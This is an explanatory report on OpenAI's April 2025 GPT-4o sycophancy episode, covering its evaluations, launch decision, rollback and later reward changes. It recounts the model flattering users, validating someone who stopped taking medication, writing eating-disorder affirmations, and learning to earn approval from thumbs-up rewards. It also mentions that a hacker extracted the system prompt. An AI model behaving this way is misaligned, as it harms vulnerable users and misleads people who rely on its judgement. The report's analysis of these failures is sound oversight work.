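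A mathematics problem that includes no user opinion can't show whether a model agrees with users too readily. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of an assistant built on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, and the others had system prompts that called for accuracy first, gentle agreeableness, or agreement even at the expense of the facts. Each version answered factual questions and then faced a simulated user who kept pressing for a different answer. Accuracy under this pressure was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the version told to agree even at the expense of the facts. All four ran on the same underlying model, so a test that asks each question once, with no pushback, would probably have missed much of this difference.

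Fixed prompts with no user history also cannot show whether memory makes a model more sycophantic. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that features like memory make each person's ChatGPT slightly different. To test these versions, OpenAI would have to invent users with realistic histories, and no set of invented users could cover everyone.

### Expert testers

OpenAI's "vibe checks" are meant to catch problems that automated tests miss. Experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to each candidate model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The version in force in April, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has a section titled "Don't be sycophantic", under which the assistant should act as a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise".

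The examples in that section show how hard a violation can be to notice. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku that lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The unacceptable reply calls the poem evocative and praises its vivid image. The acceptable reply is almost as warm, but it mentions the syllables and suggests an improvement. A tester who saw the unacceptable reply in conversation could easily mistake it for good manners, because its fault is what it leaves out.

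Testers are also unusual users. Lambert suggests that many people at leading laboratories use clever prompts that draw out a model's best performance, so they see less of what an average person sees. Still, some of OpenAI's testers reported that HH "felt" slightly off. Such a feeling can show that a model has changed for the worse, but not by how much or for whom.

### Safety evaluations

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI had designed most of them around a malicious user trying to get dangerous output from the model. Flattery harms users with no bad intent, and a flattering reply may contain nothing that a safety test would prohibit. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. These were closer to the problem, but a direct question about suicide is an easier case than a user who describes a reckless decision and hopes to hear that it was brave. OpenAI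 has not published HH's results on these tests, though HH was among the candidates with the best safety scores.

OpenAI also had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block releases. It reserved catastrophic-risk tests and attacks by specialist testers for potentially frontier models or risky new products. It expected HH to be a fairly subtle update, so those checks probably did not apply. Georgetown Law notes that, ten days before the release, OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before deployment. It also notes that the Financial Times had reported cuts to the time and resources for safety testing, but gives no evidence that either change affected HH.

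### The missing sycophancy test

None of the checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also working on sycophancy tests, but none of this had reached the release process. This is surprising because OpenAI had already begun to turn the Model Spec into tests. Its February post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), describes a set of difficult prompts for checking how well models follow each principle in the document. OpenAI published the prompts, so it had at least the raw material for a test about ten weeks before HH came out. Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found it concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

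OpenAI could also have used an existing test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of prompts, one from Anthropic and one from Sharma and colleagues.

It is less clear that these would have caught HH. Anthropic's prompts, as Naveed and Fain describe them, measure how often a model's answer matches a view the user has stated, for example on politics or philosophy. On one of the three datasets, a survey of opinions about language technology, their default assistant agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, against 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the version instructed to agree. With a default this high, a developer can learn little from a new release's score without comparing it with the scores of earlier releases.

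A reply can also flatter a user without agreeing with them. In one Model Spec example, a user says that a definition of the electoral college seems "kind of bad". OpenAI considers it sycophantic to reply that the definition is great and needs no changes, even though this contradicts the user. A test of agreement would score that reply as independent-minded.

One test from Sharma and colleagues comes closer to measuring HH's fault. It checks whether an assistant judges the same work more kindly when the user claims to like it or to have written it. But a model that praises all work lavishly could pass, because its feedback would be similar in every case. Williams and colleagues had also found that many of their harmful policies looked normal on public tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, accepts that the company should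 have tested for sycophancy but asks what the tests would have shown.

A more direct test would give the new version and several older ones the same weak business plans and count how often each recommends going ahead. It would need versions older than GG, which may already have been too flattering. OpenAI would also need to set a score above which it would refuse to launch, since a test used only to track progress, like those for deception, might not have stopped HH.

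### What the A/B test measured

In the A/B test, OpenAI gave HH to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like HH, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

These measurements had much the same flaw as the training. OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, then used those clicks to help decide whether HH was better. Clicks would rise whether the model had become more useful or had learned to flatter. Side-by-side choices and daily visits are separate measurements, but they also come from people reacting to answers to their own questions. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that this arrangement probably produces sycophancy, which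 fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues.

A user's first reaction may also differ from their later judgement. Goldman writes that ChatGPT's praise of her ideas felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her they were second-rate. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the OpenAI Podcast that OpenAI cares about long-term retention, and that users still coming back after three months are a sign that the company did something right. A trial of HH could hardly have measured three-month retention, because GG, the version it replaced, was only about a month old.

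Naveed and Fain's experiments suggest that user approval may be a poor guide to an assistant's accuracy. They had 200 participants discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 get feedback from one of them on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first assistant as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the default and the version told to agree about the same, although accuracy under pressure was 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the version told to agree. A developer relying on these ratings would have seen no reason to reject a change from the first to the second. The comparison with HH is imperfect, because the versions differed only in their system prompts, each had only about 50 participants per study, and the experiments didn't measure whether people came back.

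Harm to a few people is especially hard to see in averages. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a model seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a full release could affect up to 50,000 people, while a trial with 100,000 users would include about ten such cases. Some of those ten users might well give the harmful answer a thumbs-up.

The A/B test was more informative about staleness because it collected new clicks on HH's own responses. Users liked HH, which is evidence against a stale click reward being the main cause.

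### How much a pass was worth

This example uses invented numbers to show how little the A/B test should have reassured OpenAI. Suppose that 10% of the candidate updates that reach the test are sycophantic. The test measures user approval, so it passes sycophantic candidates almost as often as sound ones, 85% of the time compared with 90%. Expert testers flag 50% of sycophantic candidates and 10% of sound ones.

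Out of 2,000 candidates, 200 are sycophantic and 1,800 are sound. The A/B test passes 170 of the sycophantic ones and 1,620 of the sound ones, so about 9.5% of those that pass are sycophantic, barely less than the original 10%. The testers then flag 85 of the 170 and 162 of the 1,620, so about 34% of the 247 flagged candidates are sycophantic.

The same calculation works with odds:

odds after a result = odds before × P(result if sycophantic) / P(result if sound)

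A pass multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, and a flag multiplies them by 0.50/0.10, or 5. A result is strong evidence only if it is much more likely for one kind of model than for the other, however many users took part. (Multiplying the two factors assumes that, among models of the same kind, the trial's result has no bearing on whether testers object.)

If users liked flattery enough for sycophantic candidates to pass 95% of the time, a pass would raise the chance of sycophancy slightly, to 10.5%. Choosing the candidate users like best can raise it more than a simple pass mark does. If OpenAI tried five candidates, each with an independent 10% chance of being sycophantic, and users always preferred a sycophantic one when there was one, the winner would be sycophantic 41% of the time. Candidates built from similar recipes would probably share their faults, so the true effect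 would be smaller.

Daniel Paleka argues in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* that releasing only the updates that improve user metrics resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of one or zero, so over many updates it favours whatever keeps people coming back. Paleka concedes that the pressure is weak, because each decision supplies only one bit of information, and doubts that it has shaped models much so far. This is reasonable for a long series of small changes, but the April candidates may already have included a strongly sycophantic model, in which case a single decision was enough to select it.

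### Two accounts of the decision

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and has since called this "the wrong call". The company says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

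Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them the team had said that HH felt off, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The reporters write that "performance metrics won out over vibes" when the time came to decide.

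The accounts agree that testers had doubts and that OpenAI went with the user metrics, and their remaining differences may be smaller than they seem. A discussion on Slack may not have become an explicit finding of the formal review, and a complaint about tone may have been a milder way of complaining about flattery. Both sides also have reasons to shade the story. OpenAI's decision looks more excusable if the warning was vague, and the team that objected would naturally remember its objection as clear. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI has not said who approved the launch or what score an update needed to pass.

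The more specific the testers' warning was, the more weight it deserved. Testers could find many sound models slightly off, but they would complain about flattery in far fewer of them. If testers in the example made that complaint about only 2% of sound candidates, and still about 50% of sycophantic ones, the chance that a flagged model was sycophantic after passing its A/B test would be 72% instead of 34%.

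### Should testers have a veto?

Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in response to OpenAI's account that the biggest mistake seemed to be giving evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' judgment. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and proposes giving the testers a veto, so that anyone who wanted to launch over their collective objection would have to persuade them first. He argues that a company that does not know why a model feels wrong cannot know that it is safe to release.

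But testers' impressions also produce false alarms. In the example, 162 of the 247 flagged candidates are sound, so a veto would stop about two sound candidates for every sycophantic one, and would still let through the 85 sycophantic candidates that testers missed. A veto is worthwhile here only if releasing a sycophantic model does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as holding back a sound one. If testers disliked any change of tone and flagged 30% of sound candidates, only 15% of flagged candidates would be sycophantic, and the harm ratio would have to exceed 5.7.

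Lambert thinks false alarms are a real difficulty. A company that stopped for every bad impression would release very little, since models often seem odd during development and it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them good, and researchers are trained and accustomed to trust numbers over gut feeling.

Another argument for launching came from Mark Chen, who said on the podcast that internal debate cannot replace the feedback that comes from release, and that reverting a model is fine if something goes wrong. Turley added that frequent updates lower the stakes of each one when the company can withdraw them. This makes sense for a clumsy tone or a formatting bug. It is less persuasive for a model that may encourage someone to act on a bad idea, because withdrawing the model does not undo what the person has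 done.

OpenAI could also have investigated what the testers had noticed before deciding whether to launch the update. Suppose a tester's flag triggers a sycophancy test that fails 80% of sycophantic candidates and 10% of sound ones.

| What OpenAI knows about the candidate | Chance that it is sycophantic |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| It passed the A/B test | 9.5% |
| It passed the A/B test, and testers flagged it | 34% |
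| As above, and it then passed the sycophancy test | 10% |
| As above, but it failed the sycophancy test | 81% |

If a candidate passes the extra test, there is no more reason to suspect it than a candidate nobody has examined, so a false alarm usually wastes only the time the test takes. A candidate that fails is probably sycophantic, no matter how much users liked it. In April, OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the A/B results, and no quick way to check those impressions. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

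## Detection after release and the rollback, 24 April to 2 May 2025

OpenAI began releasing HH to users on Thursday 24 April and finished the rollout on Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and by about Tuesday night it had restored an older version. A fix that required new training would almost certainly have taken longer, so these few days roughly show how fast a company can undo a bad update when it already has a replacement.

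### Five days in April

OpenAI did not announce HH beforehand, and its release notes gave little detail. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the update on X on the Friday, saying it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which the outlet updated as events unfolded, reports that by Saturday he had also conceded that GPT-4o "glazes too much" (glazing is slang for flattery) and promised a fix. Altman therefore knew what kind of fault it was about a day after the rollout ended. The company kept monitoring usage for the rest of the weekend.

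On Sunday, as CTV News reported, Altman called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday the ChatGPT teams met in what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call an impromptu war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, and OpenAI began restoring the older version. In a Tuesday post reproduced by TechRadar, Altman said the rollback had started "last night" and had already reached every free user. He hoped it would reach paying users "later today".

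| Event | Day | Time since the rollout began | Time since the rollout ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout begins | Thursday 24 April | – | – |
| Rollout ends | Friday 25 April | 1 day | – |
| OpenAI concludes that HH is faulty | Sunday 27 April | 3 days | 2 days |
| New system prompt | Late on Sunday 27 April | 3 days | 2 days |
| Rollback begins | Monday 28 April | 4 days | 3 days |
| Rollback ends, after about 24 hours | Tuesday 29 April | 5 days | 4 days |
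| OpenAI's longer account | Friday 2 May | 8 days | 7 days |

OpenAI has published the days of these events but not the exact times. If the rollout began between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on the Thursday, and "late Sunday night" means between 9 p.m. and midnight, the new system prompt arrived 76 to 87 hours after the first users received HH. Of the five days, OpenAI took about three to recognise the problem, roughly one more to begin the rollback, and roughly one to complete it. The people in the A/B test had HH for longer than five days, but OpenAI has not said how much longer.

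### What users posted

Many of the examples users posted that weekend were funny. Willison (2025) cites a Reddit user who pitched ChatGPT a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. ChatGPT called the plan genius, praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing, and described the product as "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the user, it also recommended investing $30,000 in the business.

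Other replies could have hurt someone. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. According to the Taipei Times (2025), ChatGPT's reply included "good for you for standing up for yourself". Another user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Bloomberg reported that case, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, retells it.

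Screenshots are imperfect evidence, because a user can crop out earlier messages or tell the model in advance how to answer. The Reddit user published the prompt, so other people could try it, but most examples came without a prompt. OpenAI gave better confirmation when it acknowledged that HH had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

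Several of these users were only testing the model. One had made up the eating disorder. Another invented a dilemma in which they had saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT reassured them that this was not "wrong". Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention someone who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it "has potential". Someone who makes up a bad idea on purpose has nothing invested in it and can see at once that the praise is undeserved, which is much harder for someone with a real business plan.

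### What raised the alarm

OpenAI says it spent two days monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". It has not detailed these signals, and "user feedback" could mean thumbs clicks, complaints to the company, social media posts or all three. No published figure shows whether the share of thumbs-down clicks rose after 25 April.

Public complaints played a large part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH and complained right away. Tangermann, in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job*, quotes Adler's impression that OpenAI "wasn't aware of the extent of the issue" until people began complaining on forums like Reddit and Twitter. This fits with Altman's early remark about glazing, since OpenAI could have known that the model flattered people without knowing how far it would go.

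The clicks alone would probably not have revealed the problem. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* notes with concern that many users seemed to like the flattery, as the A/B test had already suggested. An average can also rise while a minority becomes furious. Suppose the thumbs-up share of clicks falls from 80% to 20% among the 1% of users who are most annoyed, and rises from 80% to 81% among everyone else. If all users click equally often, the overall share rises to 80.4%. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, that 1% would be five million people, more than enough to cause a weekend of widespread complaints on social media.

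Only the recipient of a reply can give it a thumbs up or down, but once a screenshot is on Reddit, thousands of strangers can judge the reply too, and they have no stake in whether the business plan is good. Their reactions are closer to the judgements of paid raters than to ordinary thumbs data. However, people tend to share the most absurd replies, so the posts are weak evidence of how often HH behaved this way.

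OpenAI's internal monitoring had gaps where the harm was likely to be most serious. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigations team at the time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. A user whose delusions HH had encouraged was unlikely to post a mocking screenshot, and might well have clicked thumbs-up. The channels that caught HH were therefore better at finding ridiculous flattery than dangerous flattery, and OpenAI was in a sense lucky that HH produced both.

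### The system prompt patch

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, so the known wording comes from a hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who tricked the chatbot into revealing the old and new versions. Willison (2025) compared them on 29 April. The old prompt included the sentence "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI replaced this with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

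Engineers can change a system prompt quickly because it is only text. New conversations use the new wording, and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. Restoring a model means loading different weights onto a very large number of machines while they keep serving users, and moving traffic over gradually in case something breaks. OpenAI said its rollback took around 24 hours so that it could manage stability and avoid introducing new issues.

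It is less clear how well the patch worked. OpenAI said it aimed to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" but published no measurements. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that training a model to be sycophantic embeds the behaviour in its weights, so OpenAI could not simply switch it off with a prompt. Adler told Goldman that an instruction against sycophancy might only teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". If so, the patch would have removed the replies that people were posting online and left the more plausible flattery in place.

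Parakhin's argument is probably too strong, because instructions can matter a great deal. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, changing only the system prompt determined whether an assistant usually or rarely stayed accurate under pressure. But nobody had trained that assistant to earn thumbs-up clicks, and a prompt is less effective against a habit that training has reinforced. The patch was a sensible way to reduce the damage for a day or two, and OpenAI treated it only as a temporary measure.

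The change also led to confusion about what had caused the flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old prompt's sentence about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. People had reason to suspect the sentence, because McLaughlin had blamed the system message in his post announcing a "first fix", and the leaked prompts could be compared side by side. Willison at first blamed the old prompt for the sycophancy, then added a correction.

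A sentence that was already in the prompt before HH cannot by itself explain why flattery increased with HH. It could still have contributed if a model trained on user approval took the instruction to match people's tone further than earlier models had. OpenAI's denial covers only that phrase, so McLaughlin may have meant another line in the prompt. Even so, his post is weaker evidence for a second cause than it seemed at the time.

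### Which version came back

OpenAI released updates to GPT-4o under the same name, so users could not tell from the product which version they had on 30 April. OpenAI's first account, published on 29 April, describes the restored version only as "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", and its second calls it "the previous GPT‑4o version". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the update from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot from November 2024, but gives no source.

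GG is much more likely. It was the March version, which came just before HH, so it should be what "the previous GPT‑4o version" means. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with OpenAI staff, report that OpenAI chose GG because it had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose by going back further. A return to November would also have undone the January 2025 update, including its newer training data, and users would probably have noticed that the model knew less. The November snapshot has a date in its name, unlike the versions in ChatGPT, which may be why the article mentions it.

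It matters that OpenAI restored GG because, by several accounts, GG was also too flattering. Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the "sycophant-y" versions he meant. eWeek traced the problem to the 27 March update, although it appears to have relied on users' impressions. None of these accounts is a measurement, but Altman had no obvious reason to criticise an update that his company was about to restore.

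The problem may even predate GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received an influx of emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The senders felt that ChatGPT knew them better than anyone else did, and believed it was explaining the secrets of the cosmos to them. GG came out on 27 March, so unless most of the emails arrived in the last few days of the month, an older version was already having this effect on some users.

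OpenAI's description of the restored model as "more balanced" can still be true, because it compares that model with HH, and a model can flatter less than HH but still too much. The rollback therefore returned users to a milder form of the same problem, partly because each release bundles many changes together. OpenAI could not combine the conversational style of an older GPT-4o with the mathematical ability of a newer one without training another model. Rolling back to an even earlier version might have reduced the flattery, but it would also have removed abilities that users valued, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test to determine how far back to go.

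Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They write that it acted like a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer. HH was in general use for only about five days of that period. The reporters do not say which version each person was using, and 50 cases among hundreds of millions of users cannot show whether the restored version was worse than its predecessors. But the cases do suggest that the rollback left a serious problem unsolved. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

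### How the restored version behaved

After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It gave a reasonable answer to this easy question, offering to explore the idea in a philosophical or metaphorical sense but adding that there was no evidence that any human was literally a god.

ChatGPT's responses to business plans were more mixed. Tangermann describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT about a scheme to match spare lids with the jars that fit them, and said they were quitting their job to pursue it. ChatGPT told them not to quit. When the user claimed to have already emailed their boss, it urged them to try to get the job back. Tangermann's publication, Futurism, tried two ideas of its own. ChatGPT responded cautiously to a scheme for people to post their piggy-bank coins to a central office, noting that postage could cost more than the coins were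 worth. But it responded enthusiastically to a service that peels other people's oranges, and when the testers claimed to have quit their job for it, the reply began "Wow, you went all in — respect!"

These three ideas are about equally bad, and a tester who had tried only one of them could have reached either conclusion. Even together they establish very little, because one endorsement in three attempts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. The jar-lid conversation was also not a random sample, since it had become famous because ChatGPT resisted.

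Adler tested the chatbot more systematically and published the results on 8 May, nine days after the rollback, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* Adler was motivated partly by alarm at reports of ChatGPT encouraging grand delusions and self-harm, and wondered whether preventing such behaviour might be much harder than the world can currently manage. Adler calls the results "extremely weird" in the post's subtitle and, in the passages Tangermann quotes, concludes that the sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI might even have "over-corrected".

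Both verdicts can be true of the same chatbot, since it might give in to users on some kinds of question and contradict them needlessly on others. The two faults would then cancel out, and an average over all the questions could look fine. This is why Adler asks whether anyone has "really tested all the variations that matter".

A rollback should also not cause over-correction on its own, since it restores a model from before the complaints began. The instruction against flattery in the new system prompt is a more plausible source, if OpenAI left it in place. Goldman describes it as part of the prompt after the rollback, whereas Willison calls it a temporary workaround. Willison's comparison dates from Tuesday 29 April, when some paying users were still waiting for the old model, so it cannot show whether the instruction stayed. Anyone who tested ChatGPT in May was testing the restored weights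 together with whatever prompt was then in use, and could not separate their effects.

Adler's results are evidence that reverting the model was not a complete fix, but they do not show that it failed to help. To find out whether it helped, one would have to give HH and the restored version, GG, the same prompts under the same system prompt. If HH endorsed 60% of weak business plans and GG endorsed 40%, about 100 plans for each version would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. OpenAI could have run those prompts on HH, GG and the January version while preparing the rollback, and used the answers to choose which model to restore.

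## How OpenAI changed its rewards and checks after the rollback

The rollback restored an older version of GPT-4o but did not change the training recipe or release process that had produced the withdrawn one. OpenAI promised to change both in its posts of 29 April and 2 May 2025. Its later publications give good evidence of one change, a reward that penalises sycophancy, and much weaker evidence of most others.

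### The promises

On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to train explicitly against sycophancy, to let more users try models before release, and to offer several default personalities.

The 2 May post was mostly about release decisions. OpenAI committed to treating personality faults, hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have stopped its release. The company also promised sycophancy tests, better A/B tests and, "in some cases", an alpha phase in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback before its release.

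| Promise | What OpenAI has documented since |
|---|---|
| Weight feedback towards long-term satisfaction | A statement that it has changed how it uses feedback, with no method |
| Train against sycophancy | A sycophancy reward for GPT-5 |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Scores for GPT-5, but none for GPT-5.3 Instant |
| Improve A/B tests | Sycophancy rates from early A/B tests of GPT-5 |
| Offer several personalities | A choice of personalities by October 2025 |
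| Let behaviour problems block a launch | No blocked launch in its later accounts of testing |
| Run an opt-in alpha phase | No evidence in its later accounts of testing |

OpenAI may have delayed models or recruited alpha testers without publicity, since companies seldom announce that they held a product back. The promise to block launches matters more, because it is the one that would have changed the decision in April. Outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI is keeping it, since a launch that goes ahead looks the same whether or not anyone could have stopped it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that can block a model, which OpenAI introduced before letting staff use Astra widely as a coding agent. But these tests are for misaligned actions by a very capable agent, and a model could pass them all and still flatter people.

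### The sycophancy reward in GPT-5

The best-documented change is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model on 7 August. OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. OpenAI also mentioned adjusting the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in service, so the new prompt probably outlasted the rollback.

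GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o with a fast model for most questions and a slower one that reasons before it answers. OpenAI tested both for sycophancy offline, using prompts that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast model scored 0.052 (64% lower) and the reasoning model 0.040 (72% lower). In early A/B tests, OpenAI scored a random sample of the fast model's replies to real users and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

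The April A/B test recorded only what users liked and how often they came back. The GPT-5 live test measured sycophancy itself, which is an improvement whatever the exact numbers. But OpenAI called the live results preliminary and did not publish the rates behind the percentages. The test compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, so it does not show how GPT-5 compares with HH. OpenAI also did not explain who or what assigned the scores. If the same scorer supplied both the reward and the test results, the model may have learned forms of sycophancy that the scorer misses, which would make its results look better than its behaviour.

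*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an outside study by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ordinary chat interface and through the API, which programmers use to access the models. The study used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded each of ChatGPT's replies for behaviours such as overt praise, escalation and reinforcing a delusion.

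In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much of this harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting by strength. OpenAI's live figures imply a factor of 3.2 to 4, which is reasonably close, although Kirgis and colleagues counted more than flattery. They also found that GPT-5 remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Their sample was small, at fourteen conversations per version, and the graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. But the graders worked independently of OpenAI, so their results give its figures some support.

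Kirgis and colleagues also found that one API endpoint completely reversed its behaviour within two months under the same name, so a measurement of sycophancy can go out of date that quickly. OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT, but the promise did not cover the API.

### Why a counter-signal differs from newer clicks

With a sycophancy reward, the formula for the flattering reply's lead gains a term:

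lead = w_1·g_1 + w_2·g_2 + … − v·(s_flattering − s_honest)

Here s is a reply's sycophancy score and v is the weight the developer gives it. The new term lowers the flattering reply's lead whenever the scorer rates that reply as more sycophantic than the honest one, however much users enjoy the flattery. Newer thumbs data changes only the click signal's g, and the clicks still record what users like.

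In the earlier worked example, three improvements each added 0.04 to the lead, which ended at +0.06, and 27% of replies were flattering. Suppose one of the three was a click signal, which the developer now refreshes. If users feel about flattery roughly as they did before, the signal might contribute anything from 0.03 to 0.05, and between 23% and 31% of replies would be flattering. Dropping the click signal would still leave 14%, because the other two improvements also reward flattery. For refreshing alone to bring the share back to 3%, the click signal would have to contribute −0.08, which means users would have to dislike flattery twice as much as they had liked it. Adding a sycophancy score that contributes −0.12 would also bring the share back to 3%, even if users' preferences stayed the same.

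A counter-signal, like the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed, catches only what its scorer detects, so the developer would have to update the scorer as the policy changes. If the penalty is weighted too heavily and the scorer confuses ordinary kindness with flattery, the policy may lose both.

### Long-term satisfaction as a target

Three days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI returned to the promise about feedback in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It said it cared more about whether people did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. It did not explain how it uses any of this in training.

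Users' later judgments are a better target in principle, because users usually rate a reply before they can tell whether its advice was good. But later judgments are hard to train on. By the time a user decides whether ChatGPT has been good for them, they may have read hundreds of its replies, and their judgment doesn't show which ones led to it.

The delay also makes the reward harder to keep current, though slow verdicts can bring it closer to what the developer wants than quick clicks do. OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o had come about every ten weeks, and HH followed GG after only four, so a verdict that takes three months will often be about a model OpenAI has already replaced. A developer could shorten the wait by training a model to predict the later verdict from the conversation, but this predictor would be another reward model that needs refreshing.

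OpenAI also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on that measure, but people may also return to a chatbot because it praises them when no one else does. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that followed 981 people through a month of daily use, alongside a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the study does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it does mean that frequent visits are poor evidence that someone is doing well.

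User approval also kept a role in GPT-5. A router decides which model answers each message, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. The router could learn to send people to whichever model agrees with them more, but it can't learn new ways to flatter them because it only chooses between existing models.

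### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users disliked the less flattering GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people found it colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to withdraw GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived. Users protested, and within days Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and said that paying customers could keep it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

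The complaints came while OpenAI was still trying to make ChatGPT safer for people in distress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety team estimated from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. About another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. On 3 October, OpenAI updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that the update had cut responses that fell below its standard for such conversations by 65–80%.

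That month Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Also in mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company relaxed some restrictions. Customers could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

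A target for daily users can affect which finished candidate a company chooses, though it is not a training reward and a company can meet it by making a better product. OpenAI had chosen HH partly because people came back to it more often. Under such a target, a warm and slightly flattering candidate has an advantage that a sycophancy test would have to outweigh.

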